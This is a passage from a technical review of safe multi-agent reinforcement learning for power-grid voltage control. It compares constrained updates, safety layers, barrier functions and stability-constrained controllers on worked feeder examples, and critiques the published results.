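SMAS-PL uses the same kind of update, with straight-line approximations of reward and cost. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of all the agents' neural networks and $\theta^t$ for their current values, each limit $m$ becomes

$$J_{C_m}(\theta^t) + b_m^{\top}(\theta - \theta^t) \le d_m$$

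The gradient $b_m$ measures how much the constrained quantity changes when each policy parameter changes slightly. CPO has to estimate it from the constraint costs of the actions it has tried. SMAS-PL calculates it with the power-flow equations, which relate the power entering or leaving each bus to the voltages and currents of the whole network. The calculation traces how a policy parameter affects the agent's action, how the action affects the current at the agent's bus, and how that current affects all voltages and line currents.

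On the toy feeder with two inverters, the voltage rises by 0.015 p.u. for each unit of $a_1$. If raising a parameter by 1 raises $a_1$ by 0.2, the voltage rises by 0.003 p.u. At a current voltage of 1.047 p.u., the update may therefore raise this parameter by at most 1 if the other inverter does not change.

This helps with safe exploration because the agents don't have to cause an overvoltage to learn which actions lead to one. However, they need the electrical properties of every line and up-to-date voltages and currents from the whole network. Mylonas, Varvarigos and Tsaousoglou (2025), in *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources*, object that the network operator would have to give this information to private owners or take part in their decisions. They also point out that SMAS-PL meets its limits in expectation, so violations can still occur at individual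 steps.

### How neighbours agree on a shared limit

If both inverters can change, they have to divide the remaining 0.003 p.u. between them. SMAS-PL does this without a central solver. Each shared limit has a multiplier, which works like a price for using up the limit, and each agent keeps its own estimate of that price. The agents repeat four steps until their parameters settle:

1. Each agent averages its estimate with those of its neighbours.
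2. It adjusts its policy to raise its reward, minus the price of its effect on the shared limit.
3. It corrects the new policy so that it satisfies the microgrid's own limits and the cap on policy change.
4. It raises its estimate of the price if the shared limit is still exceeded, and otherwise lowers it, though never below zero.

An agent that gains a lot from using the line will use more of it at the common price, without disclosing why. The agents exchange only multipliers, so their policies, costs and device limits stay private. A positive multiplier does reveal that a line or bus is at its limit, though a cost function would reveal much more. Zhang and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they argue that the multipliers contain no sensitive information because they have no physical meaning.

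The straight-line approximations can leave small violations, so Zhang and colleagues add a power-flow program that checks the proposed actions before the devices receive them. If the actions would violate a limit, the program multiplies that limit by 0.9 and the agents update their policies again. One or two rounds were enough in the tests. The check partly addresses the objection about individual steps, but it requires a central computer that receives everyone's actions. Multiplying by 0.9 also gives a current limit a 10% margin, but it would turn a voltage limit of 1.05 p.u. into 0.945 p.u., which is below the permitted band. An engineer would have to apply the factor to the deviation from 1 p.u. instead, which gives 1.045 p.u.

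### What the microgrid tests found

Zhang and colleagues trained the agents on 11 months of smart-meter data and tested them on one more month. Their operating cost was within 1.14% of that of a central optimiser with full information. Training took about 35 minutes, after which each agent took 1.4 seconds to make a decision, compared with 145.5 seconds for the optimiser.

The SMAS-PL paper also plots constraint values during training, which took place in simulation. With SMAS-PL, a diesel generator stayed within its capacity, which it exceeded when agents were trained without that limit. This is weak evidence of safe exploration, because a real generator cannot run far above its capacity whatever an agent requests. A more informative test involved a line that all the microgrids affect. Agents trained without the constraint overloaded the line, but SMAS-PL kept the current within its limit,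 and the five estimates of the multiplier converged to the same positive value.

Another test added random errors to the line data used for training. Learning became slower and less steady, but the reward ended up close to its normal level. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether the voltages and currents stayed within their limits, which matters more than the reward because the method relies on the network model for its safety.

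### Agents that update in turn

Gu and colleagues' MACPO algorithm extends CPO to several agents without using a model of the system. Its agents update one after another, because simultaneous updates can be unsafe together even if each is safe alone. Suppose both inverters on the toy feeder are at 0.5, for a voltage of 1.045 p.u. Each calculates that it could go up to 0.83 without exceeding the limit if the other stayed at 0.5. If both do so, the voltage reaches 1.055 p.u., which is over the limit. If they take turns and the second inverter accounts for the first one's change, it calculates that it cannot go any higher.

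MACPO updates agents one at a time, in a new random order each round. Each agent estimates how much reward it can add, given the new policies of the agents that have already updated. An agent's cost depends on the state and its own action, so other agents affect it only through the states they bring about. The theoretical version of the algorithm bounds this effect by how much the other agents' policies have changed, and deducts the bound from the cost limit of each later agent. A large policy change early in the round therefore leaves later agents with tighter cost limits.

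The practical version drops these deductions and only caps the average change in each agent's policy. On the toy feeder, the second inverter would then not account for the first having used up the shared margin, unless the engineer replaced the second inverter's cost with one that depends on both actions.

Gu and colleagues also propose a simpler algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, which puts a multiplier on the cost instead of solving a constrained problem at each update. It limits policy changes by clipping, which means that once an action's probability has changed by more than a set percentage, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. Clipping avoids calculations with a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of neural network parameters.

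Gu and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated robots, with a separate agent for each group of joints, and measured safety costs during training. Both algorithms began with unsafe policies but quickly brought the cost close to zero and kept it there. MACPO reduced it more steadily, while MAPPO-Lagrangian generally achieved higher reward. The unsafe policies at the start of training are the main obstacle to using either algorithm on a power grid.

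### From a few agents to a thousand

A feeder can have hundreds of controllable devices, far more than the handful of agents in these tests. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) introduces SS-MARL, which combines constrained updates with a neural network that can process messages from any number of neighbours. Earlier networks had fixed-size outputs, which limited how many agents they could handle. In simulations, SS-MARL balanced reward and safety better than the alternatives and coped much better with large numbers of agents.

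*Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) reduces communication by having agents exchange information only within their neighbourhood. But they share policy parameters as well as multipliers, so they have less privacy than in SMAS-PL.

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) describes the largest of these systems, with 1,000 agents. It trains each agent separately and gives the agent's policy the multiplier as an additional input, so the policy learns how to act at different multiplier values. During operation, neighbours exchange their multipliers and converge on a common value. Agents that did this met demand within the grid's capacity, at a cost within 0.2% of a centrally coordinated solution, whereas agents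 that didn't exchange multipliers stayed within capacity only by postponing demand indefinitely.

The method achieves this scale by assuming that no agent's actions affect another agent's state and that the constrained quantity is a sum of individual contributions. The second assumption holds for total power consumption but not for a count of voltage violations. The limit also applies only to the long-run average. A feeder that runs at 150% of its capacity half the time and at 50% the other half would satisfy it, but protective equipment would probably disconnect the feeder during an overload.

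### Federated training on dairy farms

In federated training, each agent trains its own copy of a policy and sends the parameters to a server, which averages them and returns the result to every agent. The raw data stay with their owners. FedAvg, the standard averaging method, does not account for whether a copy tends to overload a shared line. *Constraint-Aware Aggregation for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Microgrid Energy Coordination* (Haider and Mason, 2026) instead weights each copy by its reward minus a penalty for violations.

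The simulation has five dairy farms with batteries on a feeder that can carry 12 units of power. Each farm uses 1.5 units on average, and charging its battery can add as much as 2 more. When two farms charge at full power, the five together draw 11.5 units, but a third raises the total to 13.5 and overloads the feeder.

With a penalty of 1 per violation, a farm with reward 10 and 4 violations scores 6, and a farm with reward 8 and no violations scores 8. Weights proportional to these scores would be 43% and 57%. But the rule used in the experiments first subtracts the lowest score from each, which leaves 0 and 2, so the safer farm receives almost all the weight. With five farms, the lowest-scoring farm has practically no influence on the shared policy.

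The new rule reduced the average violation per episode from 9.77 under FedAvg to 0.90. With real demand data from a Finnish farm, the average fell from 12.90 to 2.26. Haider and Mason measured these violations in separate evaluation episodes. Their training curves show only reward, although the server calculated violations in every training round.

The penalty may have contributed little to the improvement. Every farm's reward already includes the same deduction for overloads, which cancels out when the server subtracts the lowest score. The remaining differences come from energy costs and each farm's share of the overload. If the farms draw 13 units in total, one more than the feeder can carry, a farm that draws 1 unit more than its neighbour has an energy cost about 10 higher, but its share of the overload is only 0.08 higher. The weights therefore depend almost entirely on energy cost.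 Weighting by reward alone gave an average violation of 4.04, but results varied so much across five training runs that the difference from 0.90 could be due to chance.

The simulated limit is also easier to meet than a real one, because the published equations let an empty battery keep supplying power. Even so, the federated farms had more violations than a central controller, which had almost none. One likely reason is that the farms tend to charge at the same time, since federated training gives them all the same policy and they receive the same electricity price.

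### Charging stations with limited visibility

Huang and colleagues train a separate policy for each of four electric-car charging stations, using a multiplier method called TL-MAPPO. The main danger is low voltage, since the ten chargers at a station can pull the voltage below 0.95 p.u. at buses further down the feeder, and the station observes only adjacent buses.

Training partly compensates for this. The cost function adds up the violations at all 33 buses, and the critics receive the observations of all four stations. A station can therefore learn how its charging usually affects distant buses, but it cannot detect an unusual voltage there during operation. Training would require the network operator to supply voltage data from the whole feeder.

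The 31% reduction in voltage violations relative to MAPPO comes from test episodes after training. Huang and colleagues also show that TL-MAPPO settled faster and more smoothly than the alternatives during training, but they do not report how many violations occurred before it settled.

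## Correcting the inverters' actions before they reach the grid

Multiplier methods and constrained updates change how agents tend to act, but a single unsafe action can still reach the equipment. A safety layer corrects an unsafe joint action before the inverters carry it out, so in principle even an untrained policy is harmless.

### The original safety layer

The method comes from Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, who wanted no violations at any point in training. They consider a measured quantity $c$, such as a temperature, that must stay below a limit $C$, and approximate its next value as

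$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a$$

A small neural network calculates $g(s)$, which contains one number for each component of the action: how strongly that component moves the quantity in the current state. Because the approximation is a straight line in $a$, a short formula gives the nearest safe action:

$$a^{*} = a - \frac{\max\big(0,\; c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a - C\big)}{g(s)^{\top} g(s)}\; g(s)$$

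If the predicted value is within the limit, the fraction is zero and the action stays as it is. Otherwise, the correction changes each component in proportion to its influence.

On the toy feeder, $g$ is (0.015, 0.015). The joint action (1, 1) would give 1.06 p.u., which is 0.01 too high, so the correction lowers each inverter's action by 0.01 × 0.015 / 0.00045, or about 0.33. The inverters receive (0.67, 0.67) and the voltage is 1.05 p.u. If the entries of $g$ were 0.02 and 0.01 instead, the correction would lower the actions by 0.4 and 0.2. Choosing the smallest correction determines how much each inverter's action changes, which a shared cost does not specify.

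The formula is valid only if at most one limit binds at a time. That condition suits an object near one wall of a box, but the voltages of neighbouring buses on a feeder tend to rise together, so several limits can bind at once.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, in which an agent steered a ball or a spaceship within walls. With the layer, the agent committed no violations in any of the ten runs of each task. When the agent was instead penalized for approaching the walls, no penalty setting prevented every violation. The layer also sped up learning, because an episode ended whenever the agent hit a wall. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target.

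These counts cover only the evaluation episodes, which alternated with the training episodes. They leave out the earlier data collection, when the agent took random actions for 1,000 episodes per task and an episode ended if the agent crossed a boundary. Dalal and colleagues expect that in a real plant, a cautious backup controller would take over at that point.

### Predicting the voltage at every bus

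Shi, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Safety Layer for Active Voltage Control*, adapted the method to the MAPDN networks. Their predictor is a neural network that takes the observations $o$ and actions $a$ of all agents and outputs the next voltage at every controlled bus, $\hat{v}(o, a)$. Differentiating the predictor gives a matrix $J$, in which each entry is the effect of one inverter's action on the voltage at one bus. If any predicted voltage is out of range, the layer solves a quadratic programme, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and straight-line constraints:

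$$\min_{\Delta a}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0.95 + \delta \;\le\; \hat{v}(o,a) + J\,\Delta a \;\le\; 1.05 - \delta$$

The constraints apply to every bus, so several can bind at once. The inverters receive the corrected action $a + \Delta a$. The margin $\delta$ allows for errors in the predictor and for the curvature that the linear approximation omits.

The table shows how the layer corrects the joint action (1, 1) on the toy feeder. The last column gives the voltage if each inverter's real effect is 0.018 and the predictor still uses 0.015.

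| Margin $\delta$ | Corrected action | Predicted voltage | Voltage if the effect is 0.018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.67, 0.67) | 1.050 | 1.054 |
| 0.005 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.045 | 1.048 |
| 0.025 | (−0.17, −0.17) | 1.025 | 1.024 |

A margin of 0.005 is enough to cover this error. A margin of 0.025 would be safe even with a much worse predictor, but it would make both inverters absorb reactive power on an afternoon when the voltage would otherwise be a harmless 1.03.

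Shi and colleagues added the layer to a policy already trained with MADDPG. On the 33-bus network, it kept all voltages within limits in about 95% of steps in almost every month. On the 322-bus network, it did so in about 80% of steps from May to August, when strong sun makes control hardest and the policies without the layer did far worse. Its results there were the best in every month among the methods that Shi and colleagues first compared, though MA-DELC has since done better without checking individual actions. The layer also falls well short of guaranteeing safe voltages, since a rate of 80% leaves some bus out of range for almost five hours a day.

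### Teaching local policies to imitate the correction

The layer needs the observations and actions of all agents at every step, so it undoes much of the benefit of local execution. Shi and colleagues therefore also used it to train the agents. For each action in the training records, the layer calculates a safe alternative $a^{\text{safe}}$, and the agents learn to approximate it using only their local observations.

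The first method adds a penalty to the training objective. Shi and colleagues treat the proposed and the safe action as the centres of two bell curves of equal width $\sigma$ and penalise the KL divergence between them. For curves of equal width this is a squared distance, so agent $i$ maximises

$$Q(o, a) - \beta\,\frac{(a_i - a_i^{\text{safe}})^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $Q$ is the reward critic and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

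The second method gives each agent a small additional network that adds a correction to the policy's output. This network is trained to minimize both the squared distance between the corrected action and the safe one and any drop in predicted reward that the correction causes. The policy still learns only from the reward.

Neither method can fully reproduce the layer, because the right correction depends on what the other agents do. Suppose inverter 1 always proposes full injection, while inverter 2 injects fully half the time and is idle otherwise. The layer cuts inverter 1's injection by 0.33 when inverter 2 injects and leaves it unchanged when inverter 2 is idle. If inverter 1 cannot tell whether inverter 2 is injecting, imitation trains it to make the average cut, about 0.17. If inverter 2 also cuts by about 0.17 whenever it injects, the voltage still reaches 1.055 p.u.

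Even so, both methods improved on plain MADDPG, and on the two smaller networks they could outperform the layer they were trained to imitate. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which also penalises voltage deviations and so leads agents to safer states that need no correction. On the 322-bus network, the imitating policies did worse than the layer. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* combines similar learning from corrections with a multiplier. Human guidance identifies unsafe actions, and the corrections are based on how sensitive the voltages are to each action.

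### Was the learning safe?

The experiments of Shi and colleagues provide little evidence about safe exploration. MADDPG learned without the layer, so its agents could cause violations throughout training. The imitating agents learned to copy the layer's corrections, but the simulated network still received the agents' own actions.

The predictor also needs data, which Shi and colleagues collected by drawing every inverter's setting uniformly at random. On the toy feeder, one in 18 of these random joint actions breaks the limit. On a real feeder, collecting data this way would be the unsafe exploration that the layer is supposed to prevent. Shi and colleagues mention that the predictor could instead learn alongside the agents, but the layer would then be least accurate at the start, when the agents' actions are worst.

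Random data also contain few examples of coordinated behavior. If 38 inverters independently draw settings between −0.8 and 0.8, their average falls outside ±0.25 in only about one joint action in 1,000. Yet at noon on a sunny day, nearly all of them may need to absorb a lot of reactive power at the same time, which almost never happens in the predictor's training data. Dalal and colleagues found that the variety of the data mattered more than the predictor's measured accuracy. When they held one random action fixed throughout each episode, the predictions became more accurate but the safety layer performed worse.

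Two later studies do run the correction during learning. Zhao, Zhong and Lim (2024), in *Safety-Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Quality Control*, use the same quadratic programme on the MAPDN networks, with a margin of 0.025. The correction starts when a measured voltage leaves the narrower band of 0.975 to 1.025 p.u. This wide margin leaves time to act before the voltage reaches the real limit. Early in training, the rate of out-of-range voltages reached 80% for an unprotected algorithm on the 141-bus network and 50% for another on the 322-bus network. With the correction, the rate stayed close to zero from the start.

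This is the most direct evidence that a safety layer can protect several inverters while they learn. However, Zhao and colleagues do not explain how the module predicts the effect of each action before the agents have any experience. Two of their test results on the 33-bus network are also hard to reconcile. The controllable ratio was 98.91%, which by the usual definition means violations in about 1% of steps, yet the reported rate of out-of-range voltages was 0.00%.

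Mylonas and colleagues trained agents for five buildings with batteries on a 33-bus network and also applied the correction throughout training. Their predictor is linear in the actions and has an average error of 0.00138 p.u. The reported violation cost was zero in all 1,000 training episodes, while two algorithms without the correction took about 500 episodes to reduce theirs.

The method was meant to work without the building owners having a model of the network. However, Mylonas and colleagues needed a model to generate the predictor's training data, because they used power-flow calculations for a wide range of scenarios. Their published algorithm also adds exploration noise after the correction. On the toy feeder, if the layer returns (0.67, 0.67) and noise then adds 0.1 to each action, the voltage is 1.053 p.u. The absence of violations may therefore be partly due to an easy task, since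 the two unprotected algorithms caused only one and three violations in a test week. Checking the action after adding the noise would be a simple improvement.

### Layers built on a known model

If engineers already have a reliable model, the layer does not have to learn one from risky data. *CommonPower* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2024) is a software tool that derives the safeguard from the equations and limits of the batteries, generators, loads and lines the user specifies. At each step, the safeguard predicts several steps ahead and accepts only actions that respect the limits for every outcome within the forecast's error bounds. It can replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, as a safety layer does, or with an arbitrary safe one.

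When several controllers act independently, correcting their actions protects only the limits that each controller can check for itself. CommonPower leaves shared limits to a second stage, in which the grid operator balances the network by adjusting its own generators or other equipment. For inverters on a feeder, this leaves the hardest part of the problem to the operator.

The tool's published benchmark has a single agent with one household battery and perfect forecasts. Eichelbeck and colleagues trained some agents with the safeguard and others without it, then tested all of them with it. Agents trained without the safeguard, but with a fixed penalty for violations, had the lowest electricity cost over five test weeks, at €22.78. The cost was €24.50 for the best agents trained with the safeguard and €18.55 for an optimal controller. Eichelbeck and colleagues suspect that the agents trained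 without the safeguard explored better. However, those agents caused frequent violations during training, and a real battery would need the safeguard from the first day.

A safety layer can also hide information from the agents. On the toy feeder, it corrects both (1, 1) and (0.8, 0.8) to (0.67, 0.67). Both proposals therefore produce the same voltage and reward, so the agents can't learn that the second was closer to being safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They show that it does more harm when the correction is part of the policy and training passes derivatives through it than when the agent treats the correction as part of its environment. With suitable remedies, however, the first approach can match or outperform the second.

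A common remedy is to penalize each correction in proportion to its size. The corrections in the example have lengths 0.47 and 0.19, so the penalty distinguishes the two proposals again. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Price-Based Demand Response* (Markgraf and Althoff, 2023) tested this on five simulated households that adjusted their batteries and heating to a changing electricity price. Each household had a safety layer that planned to the end of the day using worst-case forecasts.

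| Training method | Corrections without the penalty | Corrections with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, with shared information in training | 446 | 48 |
| IPPO, with independent learning | 408 | 98 |

The agents with the penalty also learned faster. With MAPPO, the households' total cost fell from 3.8% above the optimum to 0.9% above it. Fewer corrections also help safety, because agents that rarely need the layer are less exposed if it fails. But the study covers only the limits of individual households, and Markgraf and Althoff leave the limit of the transformer that serves all five to future work.

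### Control barrier functions

A safety layer of the basic kind allows the agents to go right up to the limit in one step. A control barrier function also restricts how quickly they may approach it. The function $h(s)$ measures the remaining room: it is positive inside the safe region, zero at the boundary and negative outside. In discrete time, the condition is

$$h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t) + \alpha\, h(s_t) \;\ge\; 0$$

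with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Rearranged, it requires $h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t)$, so the system may use up at most a share $\alpha$ of the remaining room at each step. If it starts in the safe region and every step meets the condition, it never leaves.

For the upper voltage limit on the toy feeder, $h = 1.05 - v$. Suppose the voltage is 1.03 and $\alpha = 0.5$. Then $h = 0.02$, and the voltage may rise by at most half of that in the next step, to 1.04, so the joint action (1, 1) is reduced to (0.33, 0.33). One step later the limit is 1.045, which allows (0.5, 0.5). The voltage can approach 1.05 but not exceed it. With $\alpha = 1$, the condition is the same as the ordinary safety layer's.

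*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the condition to simulated agents that must spread out over several targets without colliding. Deng and colleagues first train a policy without safety constraints and freeze it. They then train a second neural network to imitate the corrections of a quadratic programme, with a penalty for breaching the barrier condition. They describe the result as zero-violation safety, but their table gives a violation rate of 3.3%, compared with 31% for the uncorrected policy and 2.3% for MACPO. The penalty discourages breaches but does not rule them out. The first policy also learns without any protection, as in the work of Shi and colleagues.

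With several agents, the permitted change also has to be divided among them. On the toy feeder, each inverter could receive half of the 0.01 p.u. by which the voltage may rise, and no central computer would have to check the joint action. This works because the two inverters' effects on the voltage add up. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, point out that two moving vehicles can each stay within their half and still break the joint limit, because their movements interact during a time step. Voltage effects on a real network add up only approximately, so an even split would need some margin there too.

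### When no safe correction exists

All these methods work only if a safe action exists. Suppose stronger sun raises the toy feeder's starting voltage to 1.09 p.u. Even if both inverters absorb as much as they can, the voltage falls only to 1.06, which is still above the limit. The quadratic programme of Shi and colleagues does not bound the actions, so it could return −1.33 for each inverter, although each can deliver only −1.

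Limits can also conflict. If one bus is at 1.055 p.u. and another at 0.948, and a single inverter moves both by 0.015, the first bus requires an action below −0.33 and the second an action above 0.13. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) identifies such conflicts as a weakness of earlier multi-agent barrier methods and proposes handling the constraints in layers.

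An engineer can soften the limits so that the programme returns the action with the smallest violation, or hand control to a fallback. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) uses a central classifier that checks the agents' joint action, with a wide safety margin, and switches to a separate recourse policy when necessary. But a fallback helps only if it is still safe when it takes over.

Xu and colleagues address this with a filter that checks further ahead. It accepts an action only if all vehicles could afterwards brake to a stop without colliding. If this condition holds at one step, braking is a safe option at the next, so there is always an action the filter can accept. In simulation, the filter also prevented all collisions while the agents continued to learn on unfamiliar roads. The guarantee assumes an accurate vehicle model and reliable communication without delay.

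The nearest equivalent to braking on a feeder is probably reducing the solar panels' output, which lowers the voltage even when the inverters cannot absorb any more reactive power. The MAPDN agents cannot do this because they control only reactive power.

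## Voltage controllers that remain stable throughout learning

A safety layer has to predict the effect of every joint action. Another approach restricts the agents to policies that engineers have proved stable, meaning that voltages settle after a disturbance instead of swinging ever more widely. Even an untrained policy with random weights is therefore stable. The approach suits inverters that act quickly and measure only their own voltage.

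*Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (Cui, Li and Zhang, 2021) develops a version in which each inverter learns independently. At every step, an inverter measures how far its voltage is from 1 p.u. and changes its reactive power by an amount that depends on this deviation.

### Two controllers on one bus

Suppose two inverters share a bus, and one unit of reactive power raises its voltage by $X$. Each inverter lowers its reactive power by $k_1$ or $k_2$ times the deviation $e$. The deviation then evolves as

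$$e(t+1) = \big(1 - X(k_1 + k_2)\big)\,e(t)$$

Let $Xk = 1.2$ for each controller. One controller alone multiplies the deviation by −0.2 at each step, so it overshoots slightly and settles. Both together multiply it by −1.4:

| Step | Voltage with one controller (p.u.) | Voltage with both (p.u.) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.020 | 1.020 |
| 1 | 0.996 | 0.972 |
| 2 | 1.001 | 1.039 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.945 |
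| 4 | 1.000 | 1.077 |

The voltage starts within the permitted band, but the controllers drive it outside. Real inverters would eventually reach their capacity, but the voltage would probably keep swinging between two extremes.

The deviation shrinks only if $X(k_1+k_2)$ is between 0 and 2. If an engineer keeps $Xk$ below 1 for each controller, every pair of settings meets this condition, and each controller can learn without information about what the other has learned. Like the cap on the toy feeder, this shared bound rules out some safe pairs, such as $Xk$ values of 1.5 and 0.3.

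### The Lyapunov argument

On a network, $X$ becomes a matrix. Each entry gives the effect of reactive power at one bus on the voltage at another. If $p$ and $q$ are the active and reactive power injected at each bus, a linear approximation of the power-flow equations gives the voltages as

$$v = Rp + Xq + 1$$

where the matrix $R$ plays the same role for active power. While $p$ stays constant, the deviations change only through the controllers' responses $u$:

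$$e_{t+1} = e_t - X\,u(e_t)$$

A Lyapunov function is a quantity, similar to energy, that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If it falls at every step, the system must approach the target. A suitable choice here is $V(e) = e^{\top}X^{-1}e$, which is positive for every pattern of deviations because of the physical properties of the lines. After one step its value is

$$V(e_{t+1}) = V(e_t) - 2\,e_t^{\top}u + u^{\top}Xu$$

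The second term lowers $V$ as long as each controller pushes against its own deviation. The third raises it, and grows with the square of the response, so a steep response can do more harm than good. If no controller responds with more than $k_i$ times its deviation, the second term always outweighs the third, provided that

$$0 \prec \text{diag}(k_1, \dots, k_N) \prec 2X^{-1}$$

The symbol $\prec$ means that the right-hand matrix minus the left-hand one is positive definite. In the example with one bus, $V$ is $e^2/X$. One controller acting alone cuts $V$ to 4% of its previous value at each step, while two acting together almost double it.

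Cui and colleagues derive the same condition from the eigenvalues of the system near its target. They require each response to be zero at zero deviation and to have a slope between 0 and $k_i$, and prove that small deviations then shrink exponentially.

The same $V$ works for every policy that respects the limits, so it keeps falling even if all agents change their policies between steps. This matters for learning because switching between controllers can destabilise a system even if each controller is stable by itself. The agents' environment is still non-stationary, but in this model that cannot make the voltages unstable.

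### How steep each response may be

The simplest choice gives every bus the same limit, $2/\lambda_{\max}(X)$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. This can be needlessly strict for buses whose inverters have little effect on voltage. Cui and colleagues instead look for the separate limits that leave the agents the largest range of policies:

$$\max_{k}\; \sum_i w_i \log k_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \prec \text{diag}(k) \prec 2X^{-1}$$

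The weights $w_i$ let an engineer favour buses with more capacity. In their small example, the matrix is

$$X = \begin{bmatrix} 0.20 & -0.16 \\ -0.16 & 0.97 \end{bmatrix}$$

The uniform limit is about 2.0 for both buses. With equal weights, the optimised limits are about 7.3 and 1.5, so the first bus may respond far more steeply in exchange for a slightly tighter limit on the second. The permitted area, $k_1 \times k_2$, is almost three times as large.

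These calculations require $X$. Cui and colleagues assume the utility can estimate it from smart-meter data, which may arrive as rarely as once a day. The learning itself uses no network model.

### A network that cannot break the limit

An ordinary neural network could learn any slope, so Cui and colleagues use one that can represent only permitted responses. For positive deviations, the response is

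$$u(e) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j \max(0,\; e - b_j), \qquad 0 = b_1 \le b_2 \le \dots \le b_m$$

Each term switches on once the deviation passes its threshold $b_j$. The slope is the sum of the weights $s_j$ of the terms that are on, and the design keeps this sum between 0 and $k_i$. Suppose $k_i$ is 1.5 and the weights are 0.4, 0.9 and −0.3, with thresholds at 0, 0.02 and 0.05. The slope is then 0.4 for deviations between 0 and 0.02, 1.3 between 0.02 and 0.05, and 1.0 above 0.05. A mirror image of this function handles negative deviations. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) uses the same type of network to control grid frequency.

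Training can change the weights and thresholds freely within these constraints. Unlike a multiplier, the limit therefore works from the first step.

Each agent learns with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions from low-cost runs more likely. It records its own voltages, actions and costs over a batch of runs, then moves its parameters against the gradient

$$\nabla J_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\nabla \log \pi_i(u_{i,t}\,|\,v_{i,t})\;\sum_{t} C_i(u_{i,t})\Big]$$

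Here $\pi_i$ is the probability of an action at a given voltage and $C_i$ is the cost at bus $i$. No agent needs data from any other. REINFORCE also requires some randomness, which Cui and colleagues take from natural fluctuations in demand and solar output. This helps make exploration safer because the inverters do not have to try arbitrary settings.

In simulations of a 33-bus feeder, each controller's score combined voltage deviations with a small penalty for control effort, so lower scores were better. The average score was 0.44 for the best linear controllers, 0.38 for neural networks with the uniform limit and 0.36 for neural networks with the optimised limits. The optimised version therefore scored about 18% lower than linear control and 5% lower than the uniform limit. Most of the improvement came from allowing nonlinear responses, and the rest came from optimising the limits.

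Cui and colleagues show example runs in which neural networks trained without the constraint produced large, sustained voltage oscillations, but they do not report how often this happened. Training used 500 rounds of 500 runs each, and that much data would be hard to collect on a real feeder.

### Faster control makes the limit looser

*Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control* (Shi, Qu and colleagues, 2021) needs neither a slope limit nor knowledge of $X$. It models inverters that adjust continuously, so a controller can reverse its response before it overshoots. The system is then stable if each controller's response is monotone, meaning that a larger deviation always produces a stronger correction. The controllers do nothing while their voltage is within the band.

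Stable-DDPG combines this restriction with DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains a policy with the help of a critic. The tests used a 56-bus Californian network with five controllers and 500 scenarios that began with a voltage violation. Stable-DDPG brought the voltages back into range in 32 steps on average, compared with 48 for linear control. Plain DDPG left voltages out of range at the end of 30% to 40% of scenarios.

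Real controllers act at intervals, however. In one of these tests the inverters adjusted only every six seconds, which the continuous-time proof does not cover. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control*, extended the proof to controllers with a time step $\Delta T$. If $u$ is now the rate at which reactive power changes, the condition is

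$$-\frac{2}{\Delta T}X^{-1} \;\prec\; \frac{\partial u}{\partial v} \;\prec\; 0$$

The limit on steepness applies again, but it loosens as the time step shrinks. The policies that Feng and colleagues trained on a 13-bus feeder met the limit if they acted at least every 1.2 seconds. Inverters can easily do this, since they can act thousands of times per second. With the three-minute steps of the MAPDN agents, the limit would be about 150 times stricter than at 1.2 seconds.

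Feng and colleagues build only the monotone shape into the network. They assume that fast control ensures the steepness limit is met, and they check this only on the trained policies. Their claim of stability during learning therefore depends on this assumption for every policy before the final one.

They tested 500 scenarios on each of four feeders. The three-phase versions represent the three conductors of a real line separately. The first three columns of figures give the average number of steps to recovery:

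| Feeder | Linear | Stable-DDPG | Plain DDPG, successful scenarios only | Scenarios in which plain DDPG failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 buses, single-phase | 5.3 | 4.5 | 2.3 | about 4% |
| 123 buses, single-phase | 41.3 | 32.4 | 29.1 | about 63% |
| 13 buses, three-phase | 19.8 | 14.6 | 5.4 | 66% |
| 123 buses, three-phase | 18.2 | 12.7 | 6.1 | 57% |

Stable-DDPG succeeded in every scenario. Plain DDPG was faster when it succeeded, which Feng and colleagues attribute to its more flexible neural network. The comparison probably exaggerates how much ensuring stability slows the controller, since plain DDPG may have succeeded only in the easier scenarios.

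If inverters can communicate, the restriction can be weaker. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the controllers' responses be monotone when added up over the network. One controller may then respond in a way that would be forbidden if it acted alone, as long as the others compensate. The proof holds for any pattern of communication links, including none. These controllers learn to imitate the solutions of a central optimiser, so they do not explore.

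### Learning while in operation

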